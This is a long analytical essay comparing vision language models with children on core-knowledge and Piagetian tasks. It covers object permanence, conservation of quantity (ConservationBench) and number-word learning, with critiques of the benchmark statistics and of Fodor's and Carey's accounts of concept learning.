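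QVQ-72B shows almost the opposite pattern on two of the social abilities, doing far better at taking perspectives than at understanding intentions. So do six of the other 29 models with published scores. These seven models' scores look much like the other models' scores with the two abilities swapped, so the columns may have been mislabelled. If the scores are right, the abilities do not appear in the same order in all vision language models.

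The classification of abilities as early or late is also open to dispute. A question about intentions, which Li and colleagues class as a late ability, might show someone reaching for a cup and ask what they want. Spelke counts agents and their goals as part of core knowledge, and Li and colleagues themselves cite a study in which ten-month-olds inferred how much someone valued a goal from how hard that person worked to reach it. Moving intentions to the early group would narrow the contrast a little, but the low scores for object permanence would remain.

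Li and colleagues tested whether the later abilities depend on the earlier ones by calculating how strongly scores on each pair of abilities correlate across models. Several late abilities correlate strongly with one another, with coefficients above 0.65, but object permanence, continuity and spatial relations correlate only weakly with most later abilities. Li and colleagues conclude that models lack the scaffolding that supports human development.

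That conclusion doesn't follow from weak correlations alone. Among healthy adults, scores on a test of object permanence would predict very little, because everyone has the ability and the scores differ mainly by chance. Scores that are all near the guessing level have the same problem. Most of the core abilities do predict models' results on other published benchmarks, which counts against the idea that they are irrelevant to advanced performance. A better test would follow one model through training and record which ability came first.

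Increasing model size improves the late abilities more than the early ones. Among openly available models with 1 billion to 110 billion parameters, scores on seven of the nine sensorimotor and concrete-operational abilities rose significantly less with size than scores on the latest abilities did. Scores for perspective-taking fell as size increased. Training models to reason step by step made no significant difference to ten of the twelve abilities. Adding a short description of the concept to the prompt raised accuracy by more than 6%, so some of the failures probably occurred because the models didn't apply knowledge they had.

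Li and colleagues also built a matched control, which they call concept hacking. They altered the images for 45 of their questions so that each question had the opposite answer. One of the original images shows a bridge of constant width that seems to narrow with distance. A model that has memorised the usual answer will get the original right and the altered version wrong, while a model that judges by appearance will do the reverse.

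Some models, including GPT-4o, did well on the original images but worse than chance on the altered ones, which suggests a shortcut. Others did the reverse. Their consistent errors on the originals are more informative than guesses would be, though Li and colleagues treat their successes on the altered images as accidental. These models could be following a rule that things are as they look, which is roughly a young child's mistake.

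Most models scored above chance on both versions, though below people, and almost none did equally well on the two. The paper summarises this as larger models taking more shortcuts instead of gaining understanding. But in its results, neither a model's size nor its overall CoreCognition score had a simple relationship with how much the altered images misled it. The control also has only 45 pairs, which is too few to show much about any single ability.

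### Children and models on the same tasks

CoreCognition's questions are deliberately harder than those psychologists give to young children, so its scores cannot show whether a model resembles a child of a particular age. *LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison using data from 1,547 children aged five to twelve in Colombia, Germany and Canada. It tested 22 vision language models on the same six tasks as the children: mathematics, vocabulary, sentence understanding, theory of mind (reasoning about what others believe and feel), mental rotation and matrix reasoning (completing a pattern of pictures). None of the tasks tests object permanence.

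The children saw different questions depending on how well they were doing, so raw scores would not be comparable. Tan and colleagues estimated an ability θ for each child and a difficulty δ for each question. In the basic version of their model, the chance of a correct answer is e^(θ−δ) / (1 + e^(θ−δ)), which is 50% when ability equals difficulty.

Larger models were more accurate, but all the models were close to chance on mental rotation, and even the commercial ones did not do well on matrix reasoning. The tasks that larger models did poorly on were also more often the ones that children found hard. Even so, the models matched the children less closely than two random halves of the children matched each other. The agreement was weaker within a task. In mathematics, for instance, children did worst on multiplication and fractions, whereas the models did worst on counting objects in a picture.

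Two learners can find the same question hard and still choose different wrong answers. For each question, Tan and colleagues therefore compared d, the share of children who chose each option, with m, the share of runs in which a model chose it. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the sum of d × ln(d/m) over the options and is zero for a perfect match. Suppose 60% of children choose the right picture, 30% choose one particular wrong picture and 5% choose each of the other two. A model that is also right 60% of the time but divides its errors evenly among the three wrong pictures has a divergence of about 0.15.

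On mathematics, sentence understanding and theory of mind, the smallest models most closely matched the least able children, who were often the youngest, while larger models more closely matched more able children. On vocabulary and matrix reasoning, the match depended more on the particular model. On mental rotation, the divergence between models and children hardly varied.

The first of these results looks like a developmental sequence, but the measure may have exaggerated it. Most models answered each question about ten times. A model that chooses an option 5% of the time has a 60% chance of never choosing it in ten runs. Tan and colleagues replaced frequencies of zero with 10⁻¹² so that they could calculate the divergence. If 5% of children chose that option, the option then adds about 1.2 to the divergence, eight times the whole difference in the example above. The measure therefore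 favours models that scatter their answers, as weak models and young children both tend to do.

The small and large models are also separate networks. Tan and colleagues wanted to follow a single model through training, but they knew of no prominent family of vision language models with released checkpoints. Their results are therefore evidence of partly childlike errors, but do not show that any model moved from one way of thinking to another.

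### Does missing core knowledge make models brittle?

A model can solve a hard problem and then fail when someone changes a small detail. It can also fail at tasks that any child finds easy. Luo, Li and Deng (2025), in *The Philosophical Foundations of Growing AI Like a Child*, argue that both weaknesses arise because models learn complex skills without the simple ones that support them in people. When the details of a problem change, a person can still rely on knowing, for instance, that objects persist and that other people see things from different positions. A model without this foundation has only the patterns it picked up along with the complex skill, and these stop working when the details change.

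Luo, Li and Deng consider three reasons why models might lack core knowledge. Models may need innate faculties they don't have. They may have the knowledge, but spread so thinly through the network that they cannot retrieve it. Or the problem may be that they are trained on elementary and advanced material together, whereas a child encounters the elementary material first. The authors do not think models necessarily need innate faculties. They propose using physics software to simulate large numbers of psychology experiments and training models on these simulations.

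This proposal would be a good test of the argument. If training on simple tasks about hidden objects made a model more reliable at advanced reasoning, the simple abilities would be supporting the advanced ones, as Luo and colleagues claim. They have not run this test. Their evidence is mainly CoreCognition, on which all three of them also worked, and it only partly supports the argument. If weak foundations caused brittleness, models with higher scores should have been harder to mislead with altered images, but there was no such simple relationship.

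One reply is that models may learn the same abilities in a different order. People often write about what others want and why, but they rarely write that a cup still exists after someone puts it in a cupboard. A learner that depends mostly on text could therefore learn about intentions early and about hidden objects late. Luo and colleagues concede that advanced reasoning might be possible without the human foundation. This reply explains the unusual order of the scores well, but it does not show that the advanced abilities are sound, because people with Williams syndrome could also talk fluently about living things without the concepts that normally support it.

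Another reply is that many of the failures are visual. In one of CoreCognition's tests of object permanence, someone hides a ball under one of several cups and moves the cups around, and the model has to say where the ball is. A model that picks the wrong cup has lost track of the ball rather than concluded that it no longer exists, since no cup would then be the right answer. An adult who looked away for a moment would make the same mistake.

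Newer tests suggest that such visual difficulties are common. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 elementary questions, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged only 86% when they had to get every repeated attempt and close variant of a question right. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. Extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text and symbols, as one would expect if the models had misread the picture before they started to reason.

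The 73% is a share of errors, so it depends on how many visual questions the exam contained and how hard they were. Kelly and colleagues also kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had failed it in four attempts. The figure doesn't mean that models get 73% of visual questions wrong, or that vision causes the same share of failures elsewhere.

Other results support the same conclusion, however. *HumanSightBench* (2026) uses 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, and excludes ambiguous ones so that errors reflect poor perception instead of misunderstanding. It reports consistent weaknesses among the models. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), which includes tasks such as counting tangled loops, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 9 of 85 problems and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved 3, while three people averaged 96%. These low scores are not good evidence that the models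 lack the concept of a loop.

Models' visual skills are also improving quickly. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress on the exam in the six months before November 2026. CoreCognition's published scores come from models released in 2025 or earlier, so its low scores for object permanence may be out of date.

Poor vision probably doesn't explain everything. Describing the relevant concept raised CoreCognition scores, and a description cannot improve a model's vision, although it may tell the model what to look for. Researchers could separate the two explanations by describing the movements of the cups in words. If a model follows the ball in the description but loses track of it in the video, it has a problem with vision. CoreCognition cannot be used for this comparison because Li and colleagues designed its questions so that the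 text alone would not give away the answer.

### Networks that learn from video

Researchers can run a test much closer to the infant one on networks that predict video. Garrido and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, studied V-JEPA, a network that learns by filling in hidden parts of a video. One part, the encoder, turns the video into a set of numbers that summarises it, and another part predicts those numbers, rather than every pixel, for whatever is hidden. The researchers then play the network a new video and measure the distance between its prediction and the encoder's summary of what happens next. They call this distance surprise.

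In each test, V-JEPA was given a possible and an impossible video that otherwise matched, and the researchers counted it as correct if its surprise score was higher for the impossible one. It was correct for 98% of the pairs in the IntPhys collection, 66% in GRASP and 62% in InfLevel, where guessing would give 50%. A smaller version averaged between 71% and 86% on object permanence in the three collections, compared with 51% to 54% for untrained networks. It did no better than untrained networks on solidity or collisions. Networks trained on only 128 hours of video scored above chance on IntPhys.

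Garrido and colleagues conclude that a learner can acquire expectations about objects without built-in core knowledge. The evidence for this is strong for neural networks, at least on IntPhys. It doesn't show where infants' expectations come from, because expectations that can be learned could still be innate in babies.

Later work gives reasons to doubt how much V-JEPA has learned about objects. *IntPhys 2* (2025) describes a scene in which a ball passes behind a screen and should reappear almost 200 frames after it was last visible. V-JEPA's surprise was no higher when the ball failed to reappear. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) tracked surprise frame by frame in two pairs of videos and found very similar curves for the possible and impossible versions. A small difference in average surprise decided whether the network counted as correct.

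V-JEPA could not reach 98% accuracy on IntPhys by chance, so it must respond to some consistent difference between the videos. But averaging surprise over a whole video does not show what that difference is, so *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026) proposes measuring surprise only at the place and time of the impossible event. Accuracy on the harder collections also remains modest. *Time-JEPA* (2026), which adds physical measurements over time to the training of such a network, reports 57.8% on 2,048 pairs from GRASP, 2.2 percentage points more than a comparable network trained without those measurements.

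Garrido and colleagues also tested two vision language models that had learned mainly from text, Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and both scored near chance. This is only weak evidence that models cannot learn from text what to expect of objects, because the comparison was uneven. The language models were shown two videos and had to identify the impossible one, while V-JEPA did not have to answer a question. Both language models also date from 2024, and Garrido and colleagues say that such models might still acquire an understanding of physics.

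A more cautious reading is that text and video teach different things about objects. Video gives a network feedback on its predictions whenever one object comes out from behind another, whereas text explains object permanence outright, for example in psychology textbooks. A model could learn to state the principle from text without predicting that a hidden ball will reappear. V-JEPA may make that prediction but cannot by itself use it to answer a question about the ball. A vision language model with a single concept covering both the principle and the prediction should apply what it can state about hidden objects to scenes it has only watched.

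## Conservation of quantity under transformation

A child may know that a hidden object still exists and yet believe that a ball of clay gains clay when someone rolls it into a sausage. The child lacks conservation, the understanding that a quantity stays the same when only its appearance or arrangement changes. Piaget held that children acquire conservation at about age seven and that this marks the start of the concrete operational stage.

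Researchers have given versions of Piaget's conservation tasks to more than a hundred vision language models. The right answer to every task is "the same", so the tasks are harder to score than they look. This was already a weakness in tests of children, and it matters much more with models.

### Piaget's tasks

In each task, the child agrees that two quantities are equal, watches one of them change in appearance, and then says whether they are still equal. *Embodied Action Improves Cognition in Children* (Lozada and Carro, 2016) used a typical set of these tasks with 105 Argentine first-graders aged six and seven.

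To test conservation of number, the researcher spreads out one of two matching rows of ten coins. For liquid, the researcher pours one of two identical containers into a narrower one, where the level is higher. For solid amount, the researcher rolls one of two equal balls of plasticine into a long, thin shape. For length, the researcher slides one of two equal strings to the side, so that the ends no longer line up, and asks whether an ant would walk the same distance along each.

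Young children usually judge by whichever dimension stands out. Piaget and Alina Szeminska recorded an interview with a four-year-old, Clairette, who started with as much juice as her friend Odette. When the experimenter poured Clairette's juice into two smaller glasses, she said Odette had more, and pointed to the low levels in her own glasses. Later the experimenter poured the same juice into a tall, thin glass, and Clairette said she now had more. She agreed that the amounts had been equal before, but didn't see this as a reason to change her answer.

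Most children fail these tasks before age five. Between about five and eight they often pass some and fail others, and after that they generally pass all four. They grasp conservation of weight at nine or ten, and conservation of volume (the space an object takes up) at eleven or twelve.

Piaget required children to give reasons for a right answer, and he suggested the opposite answer to see whether they would defend their own. *Inhibitory control and visuo-spatial reversibility in Piaget's seminal number conservation task* (Borst, Simon and colleagues, 2013) lists the three reasons he looked for: identity (nobody added or removed any coins), compensation (the row is longer but has wider gaps) and reversibility (someone could push the coins back together).

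The American psychologist Jerome Bruner disputed the importance of reversibility. He thought that children learn to hold on to the idea of identity even when appearances conflict with it, and that mentally undoing a change may be no more than manipulating a mental image. Borst and colleagues looked for signs of this mental undoing in 13 adults. Those who were quicker to imagine a spread-out row shrinking were also quicker to see that the two rows were still equal in number. This suggests that adults do undo the change mentally, but they seem to do it with images, so the result fits Bruner's view about as well as Piaget's.

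The same adults showed stronger brain signals of conflict when the longer row did not contain more items. Apparently even adults have to suppress the habit of assuming that a longer row has more. A child could therefore understand conservation and still fail the task because they can't suppress this habit.

Children can also pass without understanding, which is easy to miss when nobody checks their reasons. Lozada and Carro asked children to explain their answers but scored only the answers. Of the 58 children who did the pouring and rolling themselves, 25 said "the same" on all seven tasks, compared with 12 of the 47 who only watched. Handling the material may well have helped these children understand. But the amount never changed in any task, so a child who had only become more inclined to say "the same" would also have had a perfect score.

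### Do the tasks mislead children?

In 1974, James McGarrigle and Margaret Donaldson objected that the experimenter's behaviour may mislead children. An adult who carefully rearranges a row of counters and then repeats a question seems to be asking about the row's length, which has just changed. So they had a "naughty teddy bear" disturb the counters, apparently to spoil the game. As *Pragmatics in the False-Belief Task* notes, the task's structure stays the same, but more children answer correctly.

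JoVE, which publishes filmed experiments, reports a replication with 20 children aged four to six. The children answered correctly only 12% of the time when the experimenter moved the objects on purpose, compared with 62% when the bear moved them.

Distraction could also explain the improvement. A child who was laughing at the bear and missed what it did to the row would also say "the same". Having the bear sometimes take a counter away would show whether children were following the change.

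Gelman (1978), in *Cognitive Development*, describes her "magic" studies, in which the experimenter secretly altered a small set of objects between one look and the next. Children aged two and a half to five noticed when an object had appeared or disappeared, and said that someone must have added or removed one. They also noticed when a row had changed length or an object had changed colour, but said that the number was still the same. They were distinguishing changes that affect number from changes that do not, several years before they would have passed Piaget's test.

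Gelman does not claim that these children understood number as older children do. They succeeded only with sets of about two to five objects and seemed to need to count a set before reasoning about it. An older child can see that two rows match one to one and work out that they remain equal without knowing how many objects each contains.

Gelman draws a similar conclusion from training studies. Botvin and Murray took first-graders who had failed conservation tasks and had some of them discuss weight and mass with children who had passed. Others only heard the conflicting answers. Both groups improved dramatically, including on number and amount, which the discussion had not covered. They mostly explained their new answers by saying that nothing had been added or removed, whereas the children who had passed from the start more often mentioned compensation and reversibility, so the improved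 children were not just repeating what they had heard. Gelman thinks such a brief lesson must have uncovered knowledge the children already had.

Difficulty with the words "more" and "less" does not seem to be the main reason children fail conservation tasks. Holland and Palermo easily taught four- and five-year-olds to use the two words correctly, but success in this training was unrelated to conservation. Gelman cites a study by Rybash, Roodin and Sullivan which suggests that some children fail the liquid task because they forget how things looked at the start.

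For small numbers, then, children at about seven seem more to be extending a concept they already have to larger sets and more misleading displays than acquiring a new one. This conclusion doesn't apply to juice or clay, which children can't count. Carey's explanation that children revise their theory of matter could still be right for those cases.

### GPT-4o and the single picture

An early result for models seemed to reverse the usual order. *Vision Language Models Know Law of Conservation Without Understanding More-or-Less* (Luo, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) expanded the conservation questions in CoreCognition into ConserveBench, a set of 365 questions. In the transformation items, the model received three pictures, showing the starting state, a hand moving or pouring something, and the result, with a prompt describing them as a continuous process. In the single-picture items, it received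 only a final scene, such as two rows of coins with one row more spread out, and had to compare the rows.

GPT-4o answered 97.44% of the transformation items correctly but only 31.22% of the single-picture items. On the single pictures about number, it got 21 of 95 right. In all 74 errors it chose the more tightly packed row as containing more, which is not the answer a young child would give. Random miscounting would not produce such consistent errors, so GPT-4o was probably following a rule about density.

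Luo and colleagues concluded that the model had grasped conservation but not the meaning of "more". This would be strange in a person, because knowing that two rows are still equal requires knowing what "equal" means. But a model might have learned from its training text, as an isolated fact, that pouring and spreading do not change amounts.

An even simpler explanation is that GPT-4o answered "the same" whenever it saw a hand moving something. It could have reached 97% this way because the quantity stayed the same in all the transformation items. Its errors on the single pictures show that it did not answer "the same" to everything. But a habit of giving that answer for scenes of pouring and spreading would produce the same scores as an understanding of conservation, and ConserveBench had no items that could distinguish the two.

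### Videos in which the quantity does change

Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), including several of the same researchers, later supplied the missing items in *Vision Language Models Cannot Reason About Physical Transformation*. They filmed 192 videos of conservation tasks and 192 matched controls in which the quantity changes, and called the new set ConservationBench.

| Quantity | Conserving video | Matched control |
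|---|---|---|
| Number | A hand spreads out one of two equal rows of coins | The hand also adds a coin to that row |
| Length | A hand moves one of two equal straws | The straw is extendable, and its length changes |
| Liquid | Someone pours all the liquid into a glass of another shape | Some of the liquid stays in the first glass |
| Solid amount | Someone reshapes a lump of playdough | Some of the playdough stays in the person's hand |

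The two videos in each pair have the same objects, colours and layout. Luo and colleagues gave 112 models between three and sixteen frames from each video and three possible answers, such as "the upper row has more", "the lower row has more" and "they are the same". They combined the videos with four prompts, five frame counts and three ways of choosing frames to produce 23,040 questions. Six people answered a sample of the questions and were right 98.35% of the time. The models' average accuracies ranged from about 20% to 69%.

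Those averages can be misleading, because a model can score fairly well by repeating one answer. A model that always says "the same" gets all of the conserving videos right and none of the controls, so its average is (100% + 0%) / 2 = 50%. A model that guesses among the three answers averages only 33%, although it uses the video at least as much. If a model has to get both videos in a pair right, the one that always says "the same" scores zero, while the guesser scores ⅓ × ⅓ = 1/9, or about 11%.

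| Percentage correct | Conserving | Controls | Average | Both in a pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always saying "the same" | 100 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Guessing among three answers | 33 | 33 | 33 | 11 |
| InternVL-3.5-1B-MPO | 96 | 2 | 49 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75 | 45 | 60 | 37 |
| GPT-5 | 91 | 36 | 64 | 33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94 | 44 | 69 | 41 |
| People | 99 | 98 | 98 | 97 |

InternVL-3.5-1B-MPO, a small open model, almost always answers "the same", yet it ranks 20th of 112 by average score. On the conserving videos alone, it scores higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model overall, and nearly as high as GPT-4o did on ConserveBench's transformation items.

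Guessing would get both questions in a pair right 11.1% of the time; 27 models do better than this and 85 do worse. A model usually has to favour one answer to do worse than guessing on pairs. Luo and colleagues instead compare the pair scores with 33.3%, the chance level for a single question, which only Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Doubao-Seed-1.6-Vision exceed.

Across all the models, scores on the conserving videos and scores on the controls have a correlation of −0.51. If models differed mainly in how well they understood the tasks, a model that did well on one kind of video should also do well on the other, and the correlation would be positive. Differences in how strongly models prefer the answer "the same" would instead make it negative. If a model ignores the video, says "the same" with probability s, and otherwise picks one of the other two answers at random, it will be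 right on a share s of the conserving videos and (1 − s)/2 of the controls. At s = 0.77, for example, it would score 77% and 11.5%. Qwen-2.5-VL-3B-Instruct scored 77% and 14%.

The formula's predictions are far too low for the best models. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right on 94% of the conserving videos, so if it had answered purely from habit, it would have been right on only 3% of the controls. It was right on 44%. The formula predicts 12% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which got 45%. These models did respond to real changes in quantity, although they missed more than half of them. The claim in the paper's title, that vision language models cannot reason about physical transformation, is fair for most of the 112 models but too strong for these.

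The best models in the comparison date from 2025. Stronger models have been released since, but there appear to be no published ConservationBench results for them, so it is unknown how much of the gap remains.

### What models answer when there is nothing to see

If the preference for "the same" comes from the wording of the questions, it should remain without the videos. Luo and colleagues tested this with 62 of the models, once by replacing every frame with a plain white image and once by removing the images and leaving only the text.

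When given white images, the models kept 85.7% of their "same" answers and changed 71.5% of their "more" answers and 75.4% of their "less" answers to "same". With text alone, they kept 73.7% of their "same" answers and changed 69.1% of their "more" answers and 68.2% of their "less" answers to "same". Unbiased guessing would produce "same" a third of the time. The models that did best on videos where quantity was conserved were also the most likely to answer "same" for white images.

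Luo and colleagues conclude that seeing the events made the models worse, because they were right on only about 60% of the real conserving videos, compared with 85.7% for white images. According to one of their descriptions, the 85.7% covers only answers that had been "the same" to begin with. If so, the comparison is not quite fair, but even the lowest of the three figures for white images is above 70%, so the conclusion still holds with a smaller gap.

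Some of the questions ask whether the playdough in the first image is the same size as in the last, and two blank images do look the same. This could explain why white images produced more "same" answers than no images. The text-only result avoids this problem and still shows a strong preference for "the same".

The models therefore had a belief or habit that favoured conservation before they saw anything, and the video led them away from it in many cases where it was correct. It would be useful to know which wrong answers they gave instead. A five-year-old who gets the coin task wrong names the longer row, while GPT-4o in 2024 named the denser one. A total score counts both answers as errors, so it cannot show whether a model that stops answering "the same" is judging by length, by density or by no consistent feature.

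*QuantiPhy* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested vision language models on more than 3,300 questions that require numerical answers about physical events. The models showed a related weakness, relying more on prior knowledge of the world than on the video and text they were given.

### Prompts, frames and larger models

Children who understand conservation can still fail a test because of how the experimenter asks the question, so Luo and colleagues varied how they asked the models. Compared with the bare question, telling a model that the images showed a continuous process helped slightly on the number and length tasks, while asking it to describe what happened and then answer made it worse on them. Neither instruction made a significant difference on the liquid and playdough tasks, and no prompt had a significant effect among the 15 best models.

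More frames did not reliably help either. This is expected for number and length, because a model can count the coins or compare the straws in the last frame alone. Liquid and playdough are a better test of whether more frames help, because a model has to see whether some of the material stayed behind. On those tasks, the only significant difference was that models scored higher with seven frames than with nine. Models also scored lower with frames that people had chosen as the most informative than with frames taken at regular intervals.

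Among models with 1 billion to 76 billion parameters, size explained about 2% of the differences in scores on the conserving videos and 24% on the controls. The larger models were probably somewhat better at noticing real changes. Luo and colleagues instead read the trend as a growing bias towards saying that quantities have changed, but that bias would also have lowered scores on the conserving videos, and the larger models did not lose points there. Under either reading, the trend is not evidence of conceptual change, because it compares separate networks.

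Luo and colleagues also tested Cosmos Reason, a model with extra training on physical common sense. It did no better than the other models. It was right on 0.3% of the controls for number.

### A missing concept or a change the model did not follow

These failures have two possible explanations. A model may have no concept of a quantity that stays the same unless someone adds or removes something. Or it may have the concept but fail to follow what happens from one frame to the next, and so miss that a coin was added. General weakness in visual perception would make the second problem worse.

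The controls bear mostly on the second explanation. A model that misses the added coin can fail them even if its concept of quantity is intact. The conserving videos don't settle the question either, because a model can pass them through the habit alone. A condition that ensures the model correctly registers what happened would help.

Luo and colleagues tried two conditions of roughly this kind, each with 12 models. In one, they began every question with a definition of conservation. The models still scored 68% to 86% on the conserving videos, and 1% to 13% on the controls. They take this as evidence that the models had not simply misunderstood the task. But their definition was that quantities "remain invariant under transformation despite changes in appearance", which practically gives away the answer "the same". A fairer definition would have added "unless someone adds or removes something".

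In the other condition, the models read a written description of the video, with or without the video. For number and length, they kept answering "the same". For liquid and playdough, they switched to saying that the quantity had changed. They were right on about 1% of the conserving liquid items and 80% of the controls. For playdough, the figures were 4% and 68%. In all four cases, their answers depended little on whether the quantity had changed.

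Luo and colleagues conclude that the models fail at physical reasoning and not only at vision, because they failed even when the whole situation was described in words. That conclusion depends on what the descriptions contained. Qwen2.5-VL-72B wrote them, and the researchers told it not to reveal the answer. But the control can't be solved unless the description mentions the extra coin, and mentioning it reveals the answer. The model was also an unreliable source for the descriptions, since it got only 22% of the controls right in the main test. Human reviewers checked the texts, but they could not have added the missing detail without revealing the answer.

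The result for liquid is harder to explain away. A reader who understands conservation will assume that the amount of juice stays the same when a person pours it from a tall glass into a short one, if the text doesn't mention any left over. These models almost always said that the amount had changed, as Clairette did. The descriptions may have drawn attention to the new level, but understanding conservation means disregarding the level. The 12 models didn't consistently apply whatever they knew about conservation to a description in words.

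One of the published examples supports the same conclusion. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was shown pictures of someone pouring only part of a liquid into a second glass. It wrote that both glasses contained liquid at the end, which suggested "the original liquid was divided between them". It then compared the levels, found them similar and answered that the amount was the same, relying on appearance even though it had already stated the fact it needed. This is only one answer, and the model's description of the pictures was confused in other ways.

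Luo and colleagues offer evidence for the failure to follow changes from inside one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct. They measured attention, the weight the network gives to each part of its input while producing an answer. When the model wrongly answered "the same" on a control, it gave more weight to the first frame and less to the later ones than when it answered correctly. It was also more confident in these errors than in its correct answers. They interpret these results to mean that the model holds on to the initial state instead of updating it.

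The causation could also run the other way: the network may give the later frames little weight because the wording has already led it towards "the same". To tell which explanation is right, researchers would have to increase the weight of the later frames and see whether the answers improve. Luo and colleagues call the analysis preliminary and plan such tests.

Networks that generate video have a similar difficulty, and misleading questions cannot be the cause. *Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core* (2026) tested 23 such networks.

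*Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core* reports that when an object changes while the camera is pointed elsewhere, it often reappears in its old state or does not reappear. The models had the most trouble preserving changes in which the object stayed in place. Partly emptying a glass is a change of this kind. Because these models don't answer questions, a preference for the words "the same" can't explain their failures, which suggest that keeping track of altered objects is a problem in its own right.

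The errors on the videos probably come more from failing to follow the change than from lacking the concept, at least in the best models. Their knowledge of conservation still looks shallow, because it failed when some of them were given the same kind of event as text. The 2024 conclusion that GPT-4o had grasped conservation now has little support, but there is also no good evidence that vision language models cannot have the concept.

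Luo and colleagues suspect that the problem is how most of these models process video. An encoder designed for still images handles each frame, and the model does little to connect the frames. *V-JEPA-LM* (2026) describes training that targets this weakness. It includes clips of an object changing state, played both forwards and backwards, with questions about how the object ends up. The two versions contain the same frames, so a model can answer correctly only by using their order. If a model with this training did much better on ConservationBench's controls without scoring lower on the conserving videos, that would favour the second explanation.

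An easier test to run would use descriptions in words, as for the ball under the cups. Researchers could write these themselves, stating in half of them that some of the juice, such as a third, stayed in the first glass, and in the other half that the glass was empty. They could add misleading details about the levels to all the descriptions. A model that understands conservation should base its answer on how much juice was poured and ignore the levels.

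## Number words and the concept of zero

The young children in Gelman's magic studies seemed to rely on counting, which takes more than reciting number words. Many children can recite the numbers up to ten before they know what most of them mean.

Psychologists test whether children know what number words mean with the give-a-number task, in which an experimenter asks the child for a certain number of toys from a pile. In the early 1990s, Karen Wynn found that children learn the first few numbers one at a time. A "one-knower" reliably gives one toy when asked for one, but gets larger numbers wrong. Later the child becomes a two-knower, and then a three-knower. By the usual standard, a child knows a number once they give it correctly at least twice as often as they get it wrong.

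The pattern changes around four or five, and children can soon give any number as far as they can count. They seem to have grasped the cardinal principle, that the last word in a count gives the number of things counted. Webb, Frankland and colleagues (2023) note in *The Relational Bottleneck as an Inductive Bias for Efficient Abstraction* that psychologists still disagree about exactly what the child has learned at this point. Sarnecka and Carey think the child now understands number more generally, and cite related abilities such as judging which of two numbers is greater. But Davidson and others found that children often succeed at giving a number while failing closely related tasks. These children may have learned only the procedure of counting out toys until they reach the word they heard.

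### Carey's bootstrapping

Carey explains the transition by bootstrapping. The placeholders are the words "one, two, three, four, five", which the child first learns in a fixed order, like a line from a nursery rhyme. Core knowledge lets the child keep track of very small sets of objects. The child connects "one" with a single object, then "two" with a pair, then "three" with a trio, which explains why the early stages are slow.

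The child then notices that the two series match, since each word on the list goes with one more object than the word before it. The child extends this match to the words that still have no meaning, and takes "five" to mean one more than four, "six" to mean one more than five, and so on.

If Carey is right, the child ends up with a concept that neither starting point contained. The list of number words had an order but no quantities, and core knowledge cannot represent exactly seven things.

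### Fodor's objection

In *The End of Radical Concept Nativism*, Rule and Piantadosi (2025) trace how Fodor's case against learning new concepts changed across three of his works.

The 1975 version assumes that people learn a concept by forming hypotheses and testing them against experience. To learn what "seven" means, a child has to consider the hypothesis that it means exactly seven things. If the child can build this hypothesis from existing concepts, for example as "one more than six", the new word adds nothing that the child could not already express. Otherwise, the child never gets to test the right hypothesis.

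In 1981 Fodor added that attempts to define everyday concepts in simpler terms had nearly all failed. He concluded that most such concepts, including "carburettor", have no parts and must therefore be innate, though he admitted he was not convinced himself. By 2008 he had extended the argument to concepts that obviously have parts. He argued that someone who tests whether a word means "green or triangular" is already thinking of things as green or triangular.

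The argument also applies to neural networks. A network's design fixes every possible combination of its settings, and training only selects one. If Fodor is right, researchers who compare checkpoints could at most observe training select among concepts that were available to the network from the start.

Bootstrapping seems to offer an answer, because the child forms the crucial hypothesis by drawing an analogy between two things they already have. The philosopher Georges Rey replied that a child who can draw the analogy must already be able to express the natural numbers, so bootstrapping only puts an existing ability to use. Carey called this sense of having a concept "unproblematic, but empty". In this sense, everyone is born with every concept they will ever use, but this means only that newborns have the potential to develop those concepts, which nobody denies.

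Other critics reject Fodor's starting assumption. Eric Margolis and Stephen Laurence point out that people also learn by memorising, by association and from what others tell them, none of which requires testing a hypothesis. Rule and Piantadosi find these arguments promising, but think that most of them apply only to particular kinds of concept.

They begin their reply by giving up the idea that learning a concept must increase what a mind can express in principle. People can master programming languages and other systems capable of any computation. A mind that can do this can itself carry out any computation, given enough time and memory, so it has no expressive power left to gain. But real minds have limited time and memory, and within those limits learning does make new thoughts possible. For example, a mind that can combine only five symbols at once cannot form a thought that needs six.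 If it first groups the six into two sets of three and names each set, it can express the same thought with two symbols.

Rule and Piantadosi also argue that a concept can have parts even if it has no definition. They may be unlike the concept itself, just as a text file is made of bits rather than smaller text files. The concept "carburettor" may similarly consist of simple computations that have no names in any language, which would explain why people can learn it even though nobody can define it well.

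Finally, they treat possession of a concept as a matter of degree. The degree to which a learner possesses a concept c is T(c) − R(c), where T(c) is the total information needed to specify c and R(c) is the information the learner still has to extract from its surroundings.

They illustrate this with word processors that can all produce the text of *The Hobbit*, which contains about 587,000 bits of information. If the program has only a keyboard, the user has to supply nearly all of those bits. If it has 19 unlabelled buttons that each insert one chapter, the user only has to press them in the right order. There are 19! possible orders, so this takes log₂(19!), or about 57 bits. By Rey's standard the two programs possess the book equally, although the second already contains almost all of its information.

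R(c) can also be larger than T(c), when a learner's present concepts steer it away from the new one. Rule and Piantadosi suggest that this happens when people who think in Newtonian terms try to learn relativity, and that it may apply to conceptual change generally. If so, a child who blends weight with density should need more evidence to learn about density than a learner who starts with no theory, which researchers could measure.

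The reply works well against the claim that learning a concept is impossible. It is less helpful for telling conceptual change from enrichment, because any experience that lowers R(c) even slightly counts as learning part of a concept. It also concedes Fodor's 1975 claim about expressive power in principle, but shows that this kind of power matters little to how actual learners develop.

### Networks that learn to count

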